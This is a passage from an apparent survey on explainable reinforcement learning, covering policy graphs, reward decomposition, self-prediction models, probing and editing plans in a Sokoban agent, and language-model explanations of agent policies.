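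Many people who want an explanation can't retrain the agent or look inside it. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) use only observations of what the agent does. They describe each state with simple statements, much as Hayes and Shah did, and count how often each state leads to each action and each new state. These counts form a policy graph, which shows what the agent usually does in each state and what tends to happen next.

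A human observer then proposes desires that the agent might have. Each desire consists of an action and the states in which that action would fulfil it, such as handing over soup at the serving counter. The agent's intention in any state is the probability, according to the graph, that it will fulfil the desire. If an agent holding soup walks to the counter with probability 0.8 and then serves the soup with probability 0.9, and has no other way to serve it, its intention is 0.72. The observer also sets a commitment threshold, the lowest probability that counts as an intention. With a lower threshold, the observer can explain more of the agent's behaviour, but more of the intentions will go unfulfilled.

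Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested this on agents that play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. They built each graph from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps and set the threshold at 0.5. In one kitchen, an agent had an intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it with 91% probability. In another, the agents that specialised in serving soup had an intention only about 15% of the time, because they seemed idle for most of the game.

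Stretches without an intention can be informative too. One agent had none for about 80 steps, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that it was stuck because its partner wasn't passing it a plate. An observer might also find that an agent has a desire nobody had thought of.

The 91% is less impressive than it sounds. An intention counts only if its probability is at least 0.5, so the average can't be lower than that. An agent that acted at random also scored high on fulfilment, because in a few states random actions eventually lead to a delivery. It was in such states less than 0.1% of the time, so its overall record still shows that it acted at random. But someone who asked about one of those states would be told that the agent intended to serve the soup.

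The intention-quotient that Cano Córdoba and colleagues use wouldn't necessarily catch this mistake. It compares the agent with the best and worst possible policies. In a state where the best policy always serves the soup and the worst never does, the intention-quotient equals the probability that the agent serves it, which is the same number as in the policy graph.

Neither method can show what an agent expected when its expectations were wrong. An observer who saw the blackjack agent stick early might conclude that it cared more about not going bust than about winning. An agent that wanted only to win but overestimated the risk of going bust would play the same way. The policy graph can forecast how a plan is likely to unfold, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues present this forecast as what the agent believes will happen. But the forecast comes from the observer's counts, so it would contain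 the true risk rather than the agent's overestimate, provided the agent hit often enough for the observer to measure it.

### A record the agent never reads

A belief map can distinguish those two blackjack players because it comes from the same experience that shaped their Q-values. But the agent chooses actions by comparing Q-values alone, so deleting the map $H$ after training, or filling it with random numbers, would not change how it plays.

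The map is good evidence of why the agent chose its route, because the same falls into the trap during training lowered the value of the short route and put the trap on the map. But if a reason has to be an internal state that carries information about the trap and also affects the choice, neither table qualifies, because the map doesn't affect the choice and the Q-values don't represent the trap in particular.

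Another reviewer of Yau and colleagues' paper asked how anyone could confirm that the maps show intent, and suggested using them to change the agent's behaviour. An engineer could remove some of the busts from the blackjack agent's training data, so that they occur as often as in the real game, and then retrain the agent. If it stopped sticking early, its expectation of going bust was probably the cause. This result is very likely for an agent that uses tables, because the equation shows how much each expected bust lowers the value of hitting. The experiment would be more useful with neural networks, where the outcome is much less certain.

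Such an experiment changes the agent's experience and requires retraining. A more direct test would be to edit the forecast in a trained agent and see whether its choice changes, but this can work only if the agent uses the forecast to choose.

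## Agents that choose by the predictions they report

The simplest way to build an agent that uses its forecasts to choose is to split up the reward. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of an agent that swerves in a racing game. A single action value doesn't show whether it swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. But the game's designers wrote separate terms for progress and crashes into the reward, so the agent can learn a separate Q-value for each kind of reward $c$ and choose by their sum:

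$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

At the fork, the rewards come from steps, the goal and the trap:

| | Steps | Goal | Trap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | −8 | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Short way | −4 | 16 | −4 | 8 |
| Difference | −4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the bottom row a reward difference explanation. This agent adds up the parts every time it chooses, so if an engineer erased the −4 for the trap, the short way would score the same as the long one. A belief map gives the same breakdown, but an agent with a belief map never uses it to choose.

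### Parts that assume different futures

The parts are accurate only if they all predict the same future. An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), trains each part as if the agent would go on to pursue only that part's reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested HRA in a small grid that contained gold and treasure. When the agent stood directly below the treasure, it walked into a wall repeatedly until the episode ended. The reason was visible in its Q-values. Taking the treasure would end the episode, whereas bumping into the wall seemed to leave both rewards available, because the part for gold predicted that the agent would then fetch the gold and the part for treasure predicted that it would fetch the treasure.

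Juozapaitis and colleagues' own method finds the action with the largest total value in the next state, then uses that action to update every part. They proved that when the values are stored in tables, each part converges to its correct value for the best policy, under the usual conditions for Q-learning.

The HRA agent's explanation was faithful, because the value it had stored for gold made it move into the wall. But the explanation was wrong as a prediction, because the agent never collected any gold.

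The parts exposed other problems in Lunar Lander, a standard task in which the agent fires a rocket's engines to land it on a pad. Even close to the ground, agents that landed well chose their actions almost entirely by "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide learning, such as a reward for getting closer to the pad. The penalty for crashing hardly affected their choices. The HRA agent also predicted large positive values for some penalties, an impossible result that the totals would have hidden. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this error to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights.

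### Predicting more than rewards

This method can't explain much if the reward has only one part. In cart-pole, the agent earns 1 point for every step until the episode ends, and in many games it is rewarded only for winning. Lin and colleagues therefore let designers name any property of the future they think users will understand, such as energy use or time spent in a region. For each of these features, a network predicts the discounted total that the agent will accumulate if it takes an action and then follows its policy. In their embedded self-prediction (ESP) model, a second network, the combining function $\hat{C}$, turns the list of predictions $\hat{Q}_F$ into the action value:

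$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \hat{C}\big(\hat{Q}_F(s,a)\big)$$

The combining function has no other input. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the rewards and the combining function adds them up.

At the fork, the features could be the number of steps, reaching the goal and falling into the trap. The predictions would be 8, 1 and 0 for the long way and 4, 0.8 and 0.2 for the short way. Weights of −1, 20 and −20 give the earlier values of 12 and 8. If an engineer changed the short way's predictions to 4, 1 and 0, its value would rise to 16 and the agent would take the short way without retraining.

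### Circular training

The predictions describe what will happen if the agent follows its policy, but the policy depends on the predictions. When training improves a prediction, the agent may start to act differently, which can make its other predictions wrong.

Lin and colleagues deal with this by training both networks together on random batches of past experience. Each learning step moves the predictions and the action value towards separate targets:

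$$\text{predictions: } F + \gamma\,\hat{Q}'_F(s',a') \qquad \text{action value: } r + \beta\,\hat{Q}'(s',a')$$

$F$ holds the features the agent has just observed, $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are discount factors, and $a'$ is the action with the highest value in the next state $s'$. $\hat{Q}'_F$ and $\hat{Q}'$ are older copies of the networks that change more slowly, which keeps the targets from shifting at every step.

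Updating the action values changes only the function that combines the predictions, not the predictions themselves. If it also changed the predictions, the number labelled "trap" could become whatever made the action values most accurate, and the label would be wrong. A separate update trains that number to match how often the agent falls into traps.

Lin and colleagues proved that a tabular version converges when it sorts the predictions into a finite number of cells and stores one action value for each cell. The proof assumes the usual conditions for Q-learning, including that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. It also assumes that very small changes in a prediction don't move it to another cell, and that the features are informative enough that actions whose predictions share a cell should have the same value. If the number of steps were the only feature, a four-step route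 to the goal and a four-step route to a trap would share a cell, and no combining function could give them different values.

When these conditions hold and the older copies change rarely enough, the policy becomes optimal and the predictions get arbitrarily close to the truth. It is not known whether this still works if the copies change after every step. There is no such proof for neural networks, but standard deep Q-networks don't have one either.

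### Making the differences add up

To explain why the agent prefers action $a$ to action $b$, Lin and colleagues report the difference $\Delta_i$ between the two predictions for each feature, along with a weight $W_i$. They call the explanation sound if the weighted differences add up exactly to the preference:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) - \hat{Q}(s,b) = \sum_i W_i\,\Delta_i$$

This is easy if the combining function is a weighted sum, as at the fork, because the explanation can use the same weights. If it isn't, someone has to decide how to divide up the credit, because a prediction's contribution can depend on the order in which the predictions are changed. Suppose the function multiplies the number of surviving units by the damage each will do. The agent predicts 3 units doing 2 damage each for the preferred action, and 1 unit doing 1 damage for the alternative, so the values are 6 and 1. Starting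 from the alternative, changing the number of units first adds 2 points, and then changing the damage adds 3. In the opposite order, the damage adds 1 and the units add 4.

Lin and colleagues use a method called integrated gradients, which changes all the predictions together. It moves in a straight line from the alternative's predictions $X_b$ to the preferred action's $X_a$, and averages how sensitive the action value is to each prediction along the way:

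$$W_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat{C}}{\partial x_i}\big(X_b + \alpha\,(X_a - X_b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the average sensitivity is 1.5 for units and 2 for damage. Multiplying these by the differences of 2 and 1 gives 3 points for units and 2 for damage, which add up to 5.

Soundness in this sense is a weaker guarantee than it may appear, because giving all 5 points to the units would also be sound. A weight of 2.5 on units and 0 on damage produces the right total. Integrated gradients is a reasonable way to choose among the possible weights, but the points along its line may describe futures that no action leads to. Even a belief map meets the definition, since multiplying it by the rewards gives the action values exactly. An ESP explanation is faithful mainly because the agent computes its preference from the predictions, and the equation doesn't require an agent to do this.

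### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

An agent with dozens of features would produce explanations few people could take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues introduced the minimal sufficient explanation for split rewards, and Lin and colleagues adapted it. It is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Suppose the contributions to a preference are +5, +4, +2, −6 and −1. The disadvantages total 7, so +5 is not enough, but +5 and +4 make 9. The explanation therefore leaves out the +2.

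Juozapaitis and colleagues also pick out the disadvantages that make all of those reasons necessary. Without the +4, only 5 points would remain, and the −6 alone outweighs them. The agent could then tell the user that two advantages outweighed one serious drawback, instead of listing five numbers. This summary leaves out the −1 and the +2, which also counted in the agent's choice.

### Landers, carts and a strategy game

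Lin and colleagues tested ESP agents in Lunar Lander, cart-pole and Tug of War, a game they built in StarCraft II. Tug of War has two lanes, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, the players spend money on buildings that produce three types of soldier (Marines, Immortals and Banelings), each of which beats one of the others. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins, and the agent is rewarded only for winning. One version of the agent predicted 17 features, such as the damage each type of soldier would do to each base, and another predicted 131.

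The researchers trained each kind of agent ten times. In Lunar Lander and cart-pole, the ESP agents' final performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of standard deep Q-networks. In Tug of War they did as well or better, and the 17-feature version consistently won nearly all its games against the opponent it trained with. A standard agent with the same network, including the narrow channel of 17 numbers but without named features to predict, never learned to play. In these tasks, explainability did not measurably reduce performance, and learning to predict the features probably helped the agent use the narrow channel.

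Lin and colleagues checked the network's predictions against what happened when they ran the policy many times from a set of test states. By the end of training, the errors were small in all three tasks. But the test states came from running the same policy, so the small errors are evidence of accuracy mainly in situations the agent normally encounters.

Two of the mistakes they found were in situations the agent had probably rarely or never encountered. In cart-pole, the cart was near the right end of its track, and the agent correctly pushed it left, with an explanation that cited the cart's position. The researchers then gave the agent the mirror image of this state, with the cart near the left end, and it pushed left again, towards the edge. This time the main reason in the explanation was the angle of the pole. The agent had not learned how dangerous the left edge was, and the researchers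 recommended more training on that side.

In Tug of War, an agent facing a new opponent had enough money to defend its bottom base against a large attack, but it bought only one Baneling building and lost. The explanation showed that the agent expected that buying more buildings would protect the base, but it gave more weight to the damage it expected its Banelings to do in the top lane. The researchers concluded that it was "planning" to save money for more Banelings there, although the prediction covered only total damage, not future purchases. Further analysis suggested that the agent made this choice because its opponent in training had never beaten it with such an attack.

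These diagnoses are more specific than anything an engineer could learn from the action values. But the experts who made them had designed the game, and they did not report retraining the agents to see whether the mistakes went away. Lin and colleagues left user studies for later.

### Faithful explanations of false forecasts

An ESP agent's explanation can be faithful but false about the world. If the designers removed the trap at the fork, the agent's predictions would go out of date, just as a belief map would, and the agent would keep citing the trap.

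The explanation also leaves out how the network makes its predictions. Suppose the network relies only on red paint to predict traps. The agent could correctly cite a predicted trap as its reason for a detour, because that prediction lowered the value of the shorter route. But users would not learn that the agent will also avoid red floors with no traps, or walk into an unpainted trap. To find that out, someone would have to change the paint and see whether the prediction changes.

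The numbers may also carry information that their labels don't describe. This is a known problem in concept bottleneck models, networks that must base their output entirely on predictions of named concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes how such models exploit unintended information in the predicted concepts, a problem known as leakage. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), the predicted values can encode more than the probability that a concept is present. For example, the difference between 0.70 and 0.71 might depend on something in the background.

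Because ESP updates the predictions separately, training doesn't encourage them to carry such information, but the combining function can still use any that is there. Lin and colleagues found that the 131-feature agent sometimes predicted a negative number of surviving soldiers. They suggested cutting the output off at zero, which would rule out impossible values but not necessarily make the prediction right. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a stricter version of the concept models that rounds each prediction to yes or no. Rounding leaves less room for leakage, but it wouldn't suit quantities like damage.

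Engineers can at least test whether a reported concept affects the agent's choice. *Prism* (2026) describes an agent that plays Go by assigning each position to one of a set of numbered concepts. The researchers replaced the concept assigned to each of 500 positions with five alternatives in turn and counted how often the move changed. They also had the agent play random legal moves whenever a particular concept came up. This cut its win rate against the program GnuGo from 100% to 52% for a concept that covered 15% of positions, but by only 9 points for the most common concept, which covered 33%. Such tests show how much the agent relies on a concept, but not whether the concept means what a person would think it means.

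### Who chooses the features

Many deep learning researchers object to hand-made features, since the appeal of neural networks is that they find their own. Lin and colleagues reply that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks in many applications where people need informative explanations. Without meaningful features, an explanation has to point to parts of the raw input, as a saliency map does, and viewers have to interpret those parts themselves. The features often exist already, or experts can supply them with reasonable effort. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues mostly took them from the state variables, the reward terms and the ways an episode can end.

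This is a good answer to the concern about lost performance, but designers can still choose uninformative features. As Lin and colleagues acknowledge, an agent whose only feature is the reward itself could learn to play well, and its explanations would be sound but useless. Good performance therefore doesn't show that the features are informative. In the fork example, if the designers grouped the trap with other bad endings in a single feature, the agent could still choose correctly, but its explanations could never identify the trap.

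### Later uses of split values

Reward decomposition is now used beyond its first test problems. Saulières lists several works that combine it with other kinds of explanation, and Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, call it one of the main existing approaches for agents that pursue several objectives at once. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends it to actor-critic agents to help find out why learning fails. In those agents, the actor selects the actions and the critic's values serve only to train it, so the decomposed values help shape the policy but the agent doesn't use them when it acts.

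*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) uses the same idea to rate footballers' actions. It predicts features such as how long the ball will stay in the attacking third of the pitch, and multiplies them by weights that the researchers set by hand. According to the paper, changing the weights to see which action would then be best shows only how sensitive the ratings are, because the predictions still assume the old policy. The same caution applies to an ESP agent. If an engineer doubled the penalty for falling into the trap, the agent might act differently later on, and its predictions would be wrong until it learned again.

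### Rewards split by time

None of these predictions shows when something will happen. Towers and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with temporal reward decomposition, which gives the network a separate output for each of the next $N$ rewards and one more for everything after that. For the drone that can fly up to a treasure chest or down past four coins, the outputs are

$$\text{up: } (0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,3.26) \qquad \text{down: } (0,\,0.95,\,0.90,\,0.86,\,0.81)$$

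The drone adds up each list and goes down, because 3.52 is more than 3.26. A user can now see that both routes offer 4 points and that the drone prefers the coins because they come sooner.

The first output learns from the reward the agent has just received. Each later output learns from the preceding output's prediction at the next state. Towers and colleagues also tried training only the total, as in ordinary Q-learning, but the individual outputs did not converge to the right rewards. As with ESP, each output needs its own training target to be meaningful.

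Engineers can use an existing agent as a starting point for this method. Towers and colleagues took existing agents for three Atari games and trained new agents partly to imitate them. The new agents scored slightly higher in all three games (399 against 387 in Breakout, for example), but the scores come from a single training run, so the differences may be due to chance. Training was about 10% slower. The explanations are faithful to the new agent but not necessarily to the one it imitates, even though the two agents' action values are similar. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* presents a way to make forecasts for an existing policy without replacing it, but that policy doesn't use them to choose actions.

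The Space Invaders agent with 40 outputs expected a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often it can shoot. Its rewards in training were either 0 or 1, so each expected reward is also the probability of getting a reward. The later peaks in the chart were lower and wider because the agent was less sure of the timing. Towers and colleagues think such charts will help engineers debug agents. Similar charts helped ordinary users much less in the Pac-Man study, where people mostly recognised only the agent with negative rewards.

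A forecast of rewards also leaves out how the agent will get them. In the submarine game Seaquest, Towers and colleagues compared the forecasts for firing now and for doing nothing for a step. The reward was forecast to come slightly later if the agent did nothing, and after that the two forecasts were the same. They inferred that an agent that waited would most likely fire a moment later. That is probably right, but they had to rely on their knowledge of the game to infer the delayed shot, because the forecasts don't include actions.

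## A Sokoban agent whose plan can be read from its network

Lin and colleagues designed their agents to use forecasts. Most trained agents have no labelled forecasts, only unexplained numbers, but some of those numbers may represent an expectation about the future. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such an expectation in an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They found a plan that the agent revises before it acts, and showed that editing the plan changes where the agent goes.

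### The game and the agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. Bush and colleagues used 8-by-8 boards with four boxes and four targets. The agent gets a reward for each box it puts on a target, a larger reward for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step.

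The agent's design, DRC, comes from a 2019 study by Arthur Guez and colleagues. Its network has three layers, and each layer keeps a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through its layers three times. Each run is called a tick, and the memory carries over between ticks and between moves. The agent is model-free, and nobody programmed it to search for plans. Bush and colleagues trained it on 250 million transitions, after which it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen.

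Agents of this design solve more levels if researchers make them stand still for a few steps at the start. They may be using the extra time to plan, but it might also help an agent that follows a complicated set of learned rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues therefore define an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

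### Reading the plan with linear probes

A linear probe is a very simple classifier that predicts something from a network's internal numbers. For each possible answer $k$, it multiplies the numbers $g$ by a list of learned weights $w_k$ and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The classifier picks the answer with the highest score. It is deliberately simple, because a powerful classifier might compute the agent's route itself instead of finding it in the network.

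Bush and colleagues first guessed what form a plan would take. They trained probes to predict, for every square, which side the agent will next enter it from and which way the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never). The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after each episode ended. They used 3,000 episodes to train the probes and 1,000 to test them.

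The smallest probes saw only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square in question. Others saw a patch of 3 by 3 squares. For comparison, the researchers trained probes that saw the same squares of the board itself, without the agent's memory. The agent never returns to most squares, so a probe could usually be right by always answering "never". The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which takes into account both false alarms and missed cases, and averaged it over the five answers. A perfect probe scores 1. These are the averages for the agent's second layer:

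| What the probe predicts | Memory, 1 square | Board, 1 square | Memory, 3×3 | Board, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side from which the agent enters | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Direction of the next box push | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The single-square comparison is a weak test, because the contents of one board square, such as a wall, box or target, reveal very little about the future. The 3 by 3 comparison is fairer, and probes of the agent's memory still predict far better. The memory probes also gain little from including the neighbouring squares, so the agent seems to store its expectation about each square at that square.

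Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up. They trained probes to predict the agent's move up to ten steps ahead from a layer's entire memory. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the smallest ones, but did only slightly better than probes given the board. The researchers concluded that the agent doesn't store its plan in that form. Probing can thus reject a hypothesis, but it can't find anything the researchers didn't think to look for. If the agent also kept an estimate of how risky each push was, these probes would not reveal it.

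A good score also doesn't show that the agent is planning. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about language models, where information about the future may simply be useful for the current prediction.

### How the plan forms and changes

When each probe's output is drawn as an arrow on its square, the arrows mostly form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop from tick to tick. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a corridor to the nearest target. Pushing it there would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that left the corridor open. In another level, two boxes had routes to the same target until one route changed to lead elsewhere. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several often grew at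 once.

The researchers designed these levels to make plans easy to see. When they write that the agent "realizes" a route is infeasible, they are interpreting a change in the arrows. In a more systematic check, they held the agent still for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and compared the arrows at each tick with what the agent later did. The arrows became more accurate over those ticks.

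Besides the route the agent finally took, the arrows show one that it dropped, which is the kind of rejected alternative that Langley and colleagues wanted agents to report. Simulating the policy from the same starting position would show only the final route, as if the agent had intended it all along.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own agent of the same design. Their probe for box movements correctly predicted at least 90% of them 50 steps in advance. They also used the plan to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its reward. When it began such a circle, its plan had an F1 score of 0.51, compared with 0.68 at the same point in other episodes, and the plan then improved faster than usual. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the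 start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles.

A user who asks why the agent is walking in circles can therefore learn that it is still working out its plan. The circling would be hard to explain by its expected consequences, since its only effect on the board is a wasted step or two.

### Changing the plan

Unlike a belief map, the plan in the Sokoban agent's memory might help to produce its actions. To test this, Bush and colleagues edited the plan inside the trained network, by adding a probe's weights for the answer they wanted to the memory of the relevant square:

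$$g' = g + w_k$$

This raises the probe's score for that answer by $w_k \cdot w_k$, which is always positive. A different probe reading at that square would therefore prove nothing, so the test is whether the agent behaves differently.

They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. In 200 levels the routes were paths for the agent to reach the boxes, and in another 200 they were paths for pushing a box. They wrote "never" onto the squares of the short route and a direction onto the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size with random weights.

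| Layer edited | Agent's path | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits also sent the agent the long way quite often, and their success varied widely between sets of random weights. Disruption alone can therefore explain some of the successes, especially for boxes in the first layer, but not most of them. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, although they had written a direction onto only one of its squares.

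Another of their experiments is more impressive because it made the agent play better, which is harder than making it play worse. The researchers built 200 levels in which the obvious first push would block a corridor that had another box at its far end. The agent failed all of them when it had to move straight away, but solved the vast majority if it could stand still first. After the researchers wrote part of the right plan into its memory, the agent could move straight away and still solve levels it would otherwise have failed. However, writing in only the box's direction at the second layer did no better than random edits.

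Taufeeque and colleagues ran a stricter test on standard hard levels instead of specially built ones. They changed a single step of the plan at thousands of different moments and checked whether the agent's action changed to match. For box movements, it did 49% of the time. The figure rose to 83% when they counted an edit as successful if any alternative direction worked, excluding directions that would obviously trap the box. For the agent's own movements, the figures were only 7% and 21%, even though the probe predicted those movements fairly well. When the researchers gave the agent a poor plan and then stopped editing, it usually formed a better one and followed that.

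The 7% is far below the 90%-plus of cases in which Bush and colleagues got the agent to change its path, but they had edited every square of the short route, not just one step, and their levels began with a walk to the boxes. Later work found that the agent's planned path affects its choice only when it isn't pushing a box. When it is pushing one, the plan for the box determines where the agent goes. An explanation that cites a box's planned route is therefore usually more reliable than one that cites the agent's planned path.

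### Where the network keeps its plan

That later work, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), examined the network's weights directly. The 32 numbers that each layer stores per square form 32 "channels", each a grid the size of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and classified 59 as path channels. In a path channel for "right", a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will move right from there, so anyone who knows the labels can read the plan without a probe.

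When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier moves, the share of levels the agent solved dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Editing path channels also changed the agent's moves more reliably than editing with the 2024 probes, most clearly for the agent's own movements (53% against 21%). They think this is because the probes also give weight to channels that tend to be active at the same time as the path channels. A probe can therefore describe a plan well even if it relies partly on channels that don't encode the plan.

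The network extends its plan with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies the same way at every square. Some kernels copy a high number in the "right" channel one square to the right, which adds a step to the planned route. Others copy it into another direction's channel, which makes the route turn. Obstacles produce negative numbers in the channels, and the kernels pass these back along a blocked route until it disappears. If two directions compete on a square, the one with the higher number suppresses the other.

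These kernels contain part of a transition model, since they encode which square comes next after a move in each direction. The agent learned this without being trained to predict the next state. Unlike the transition model in van der Waa and colleagues' simulations, the kernels help determine the agent's moves. The same mechanisms appeared in four other networks that the researchers trained separately.

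It is less clear whether the agent evaluates its plans, which was one of the three conditions for planning. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no number in the network that represented a plan's value, and concluded with low confidence that the agent doesn't generate several plans and pick the best. But the network does perform a crude sort of evaluation, in which targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it, and the network selects the stronger route. For this reason, they described the path channels in 2025 as similar in some ways to Q-values.

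### Comparing an explanation with the plan

Suppose a separate program tells the user that the agent is taking a box to the target in the top left corner. With most agents, the only way to check is to wait and see where the box ends up. With this agent, an engineer can decode the plan at that moment and compare it with the statement. They can then edit the plan and check that the agent's route changes. If the statement stays the same when the plan and route change, it was not based on the plan.

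Reading the plan once is not always enough, because some decoded plans lack an arrow or have one pointing the wrong way. These mistakes are much more common in the agent's own path than in the routes for boxes. Bush and colleagues suspect that many of them are intermediate steps in the agent's planning, since they nearly always disappear later. When a report and a decoded plan disagree about a square, the error could be in the report, the probe or the agent's unfinished plan.

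The plan shows what the agent is going to do, but not why that is a good idea. The kernels supply some of the reasons. If the agent dropped a route because it ran into a wall, an engineer can trace the negative numbers back to the wall. Its preference for short routes is harder to explain. The agent generally takes the shorter route because the kernels add only a few squares per tick, so a short route connects the box with the target first. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the path channels don't represent a route's length at all. The researchers used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two paths. Since every step reduces the agent's reward, "because it is shorter" is a good justification for choosing a route, but a user who took it to mean that the agent compares lengths would be surprised when it went the long way.

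### Larger agents

Sokoban suits this method unusually well. The network has only about 1.3 million parameters, and its memory has the same layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look for the plan. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in two DRC agents of other sizes and in a network with no memory between moves. Their first probes of an agent in a small version of Pac-Man gave similar results. They leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

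Researchers have begun to apply the method elsewhere. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses linear probes to look for driving agents' own plans and their predictions about nearby vehicles. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) studies networks that build a route one stop at a time. Its test improves on the Sokoban edits in one respect, because writing "never" onto the start of the short route comes close to telling the agent what to do next. The routing test instead edits only stops two to five steps ahead on an alternative route and measures whether the network becomes more inclined to take that route's first step, which would show that the expected future influences the present choice.

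The one clear negative result comes from a language model. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe predicted fairly well how settled the agent's choice of action was, with a correlation of 0.77, against 0.64 for a baseline that used only length. The researchers then edited the same part of the network to steer the agent towards a particular action, but this worked in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as random edits. A different edit might have succeeded, because they changed only certain layers and directions and knew of no edit that does work in this model. Still, the probe's accuracy did not show that they had found what controls the action.

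Designers of large agents may do better to build in a plan than to search for one afterwards. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026) describes a robot-control model that produces an explicit internal plan before its actions. In 38 of 40 test layouts, steering the robot through this plan worked better than steering it through the later stage that generates its movements.

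## Language models that explain another agent's policy

Decoding a Sokoban plan gives an engineer a grid of arrows, but most users would prefer an explanation in words. Several recent systems produce one by giving a language model a record of another agent's behaviour and asking it to explain an action. Unlike a model that explains its own actions, this model did not choose the action, so it has to rely on the information it receives about the policy. It may fill gaps in that information with general knowledge of what a sensible agent would do.

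### Condensing a policy into a prompt

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, present a method that works for any policy because it uses only the actions the policy takes in different states. They first train a decision tree to imitate the policy. The tree learns from states the agent visits and states the tree itself reaches when it acts, with the policy supplying the correct action for each. This requires access to a policy that can be queried, so a recording of its past behaviour is not enough.

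To explain an action, a program traces the current state's path through the tree and turns each condition on that path into a short sentence, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble". These sentences go into a prompt with the action, a description of the game and three sample explanations, and the language model writes the explanation.

Zhang and colleagues did most of their testing in a simulated search and rescue mission with 20 rooms, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. They wrote the policies for these tests by hand, so they knew the correct explanations. "Search" agents explore every room before they clear any rubble, "Rescue" agents clear rubble as soon as they find it, and "Fixed" agents follow a set route and ignore both rubble and victims.

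In some states, a Search agent and a Rescue agent make the same move for different reasons. When the agent was searching, GPT-4 identified its strategy in 90% of these states if it was given the conditions from the tree. It never did so from raw examples of the agent's behaviour, or with no information about the policy, because it tended to describe every agent as a rescuer. It recognised the Fixed strategy 80% of the time with the tree and at most 5% without it. From the raw examples, it often predicted the Fixed agent's next move correctly but never identified the reason for it.

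The tree clearly helps, but the prompt wrongly describes the listed features as ones the agent "chooses to look at", when they are the features the tree uses. The trees chose the same action as the policy between 75% and 100% of the time, depending on the game and the agent, and the system gives an explanation only when the two agree. Even perfect agreement would not show that the tree and the policy use the same features. One of the self-driving cars that Beechey and colleagues describe turns right if it detects either a "right" arrow or a distance of 10 miles. If the two always appeared together, a tree that checked only the distance would imitate this car perfectly, and the language model would never mention the arrow.

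Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not represent how the policy actually makes decisions. They think an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful, like the rough mental models people form of other people and pets.

### Predictions and preferences of 29 people

In the user study, 29 participants watched an agent's recent moves, predicted its next one, read an explanation and predicted again. Some explanations came from the tree method, some from a language model that had only raw states and actions, and some from a human expert. Others were plain lists of the tree's conditions.

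The tree method's explanations significantly raised the odds of a correct prediction in three comparisons, by factors of about 4, 14 and 18. But the main text and the appendix of the paper disagree about which factor belongs to which comparison:

| Tree method compared with | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| Explanation from raw states and actions | 14.2 | 18.1 |
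| Plain list of the tree's conditions | 18.1 | 4.0 |

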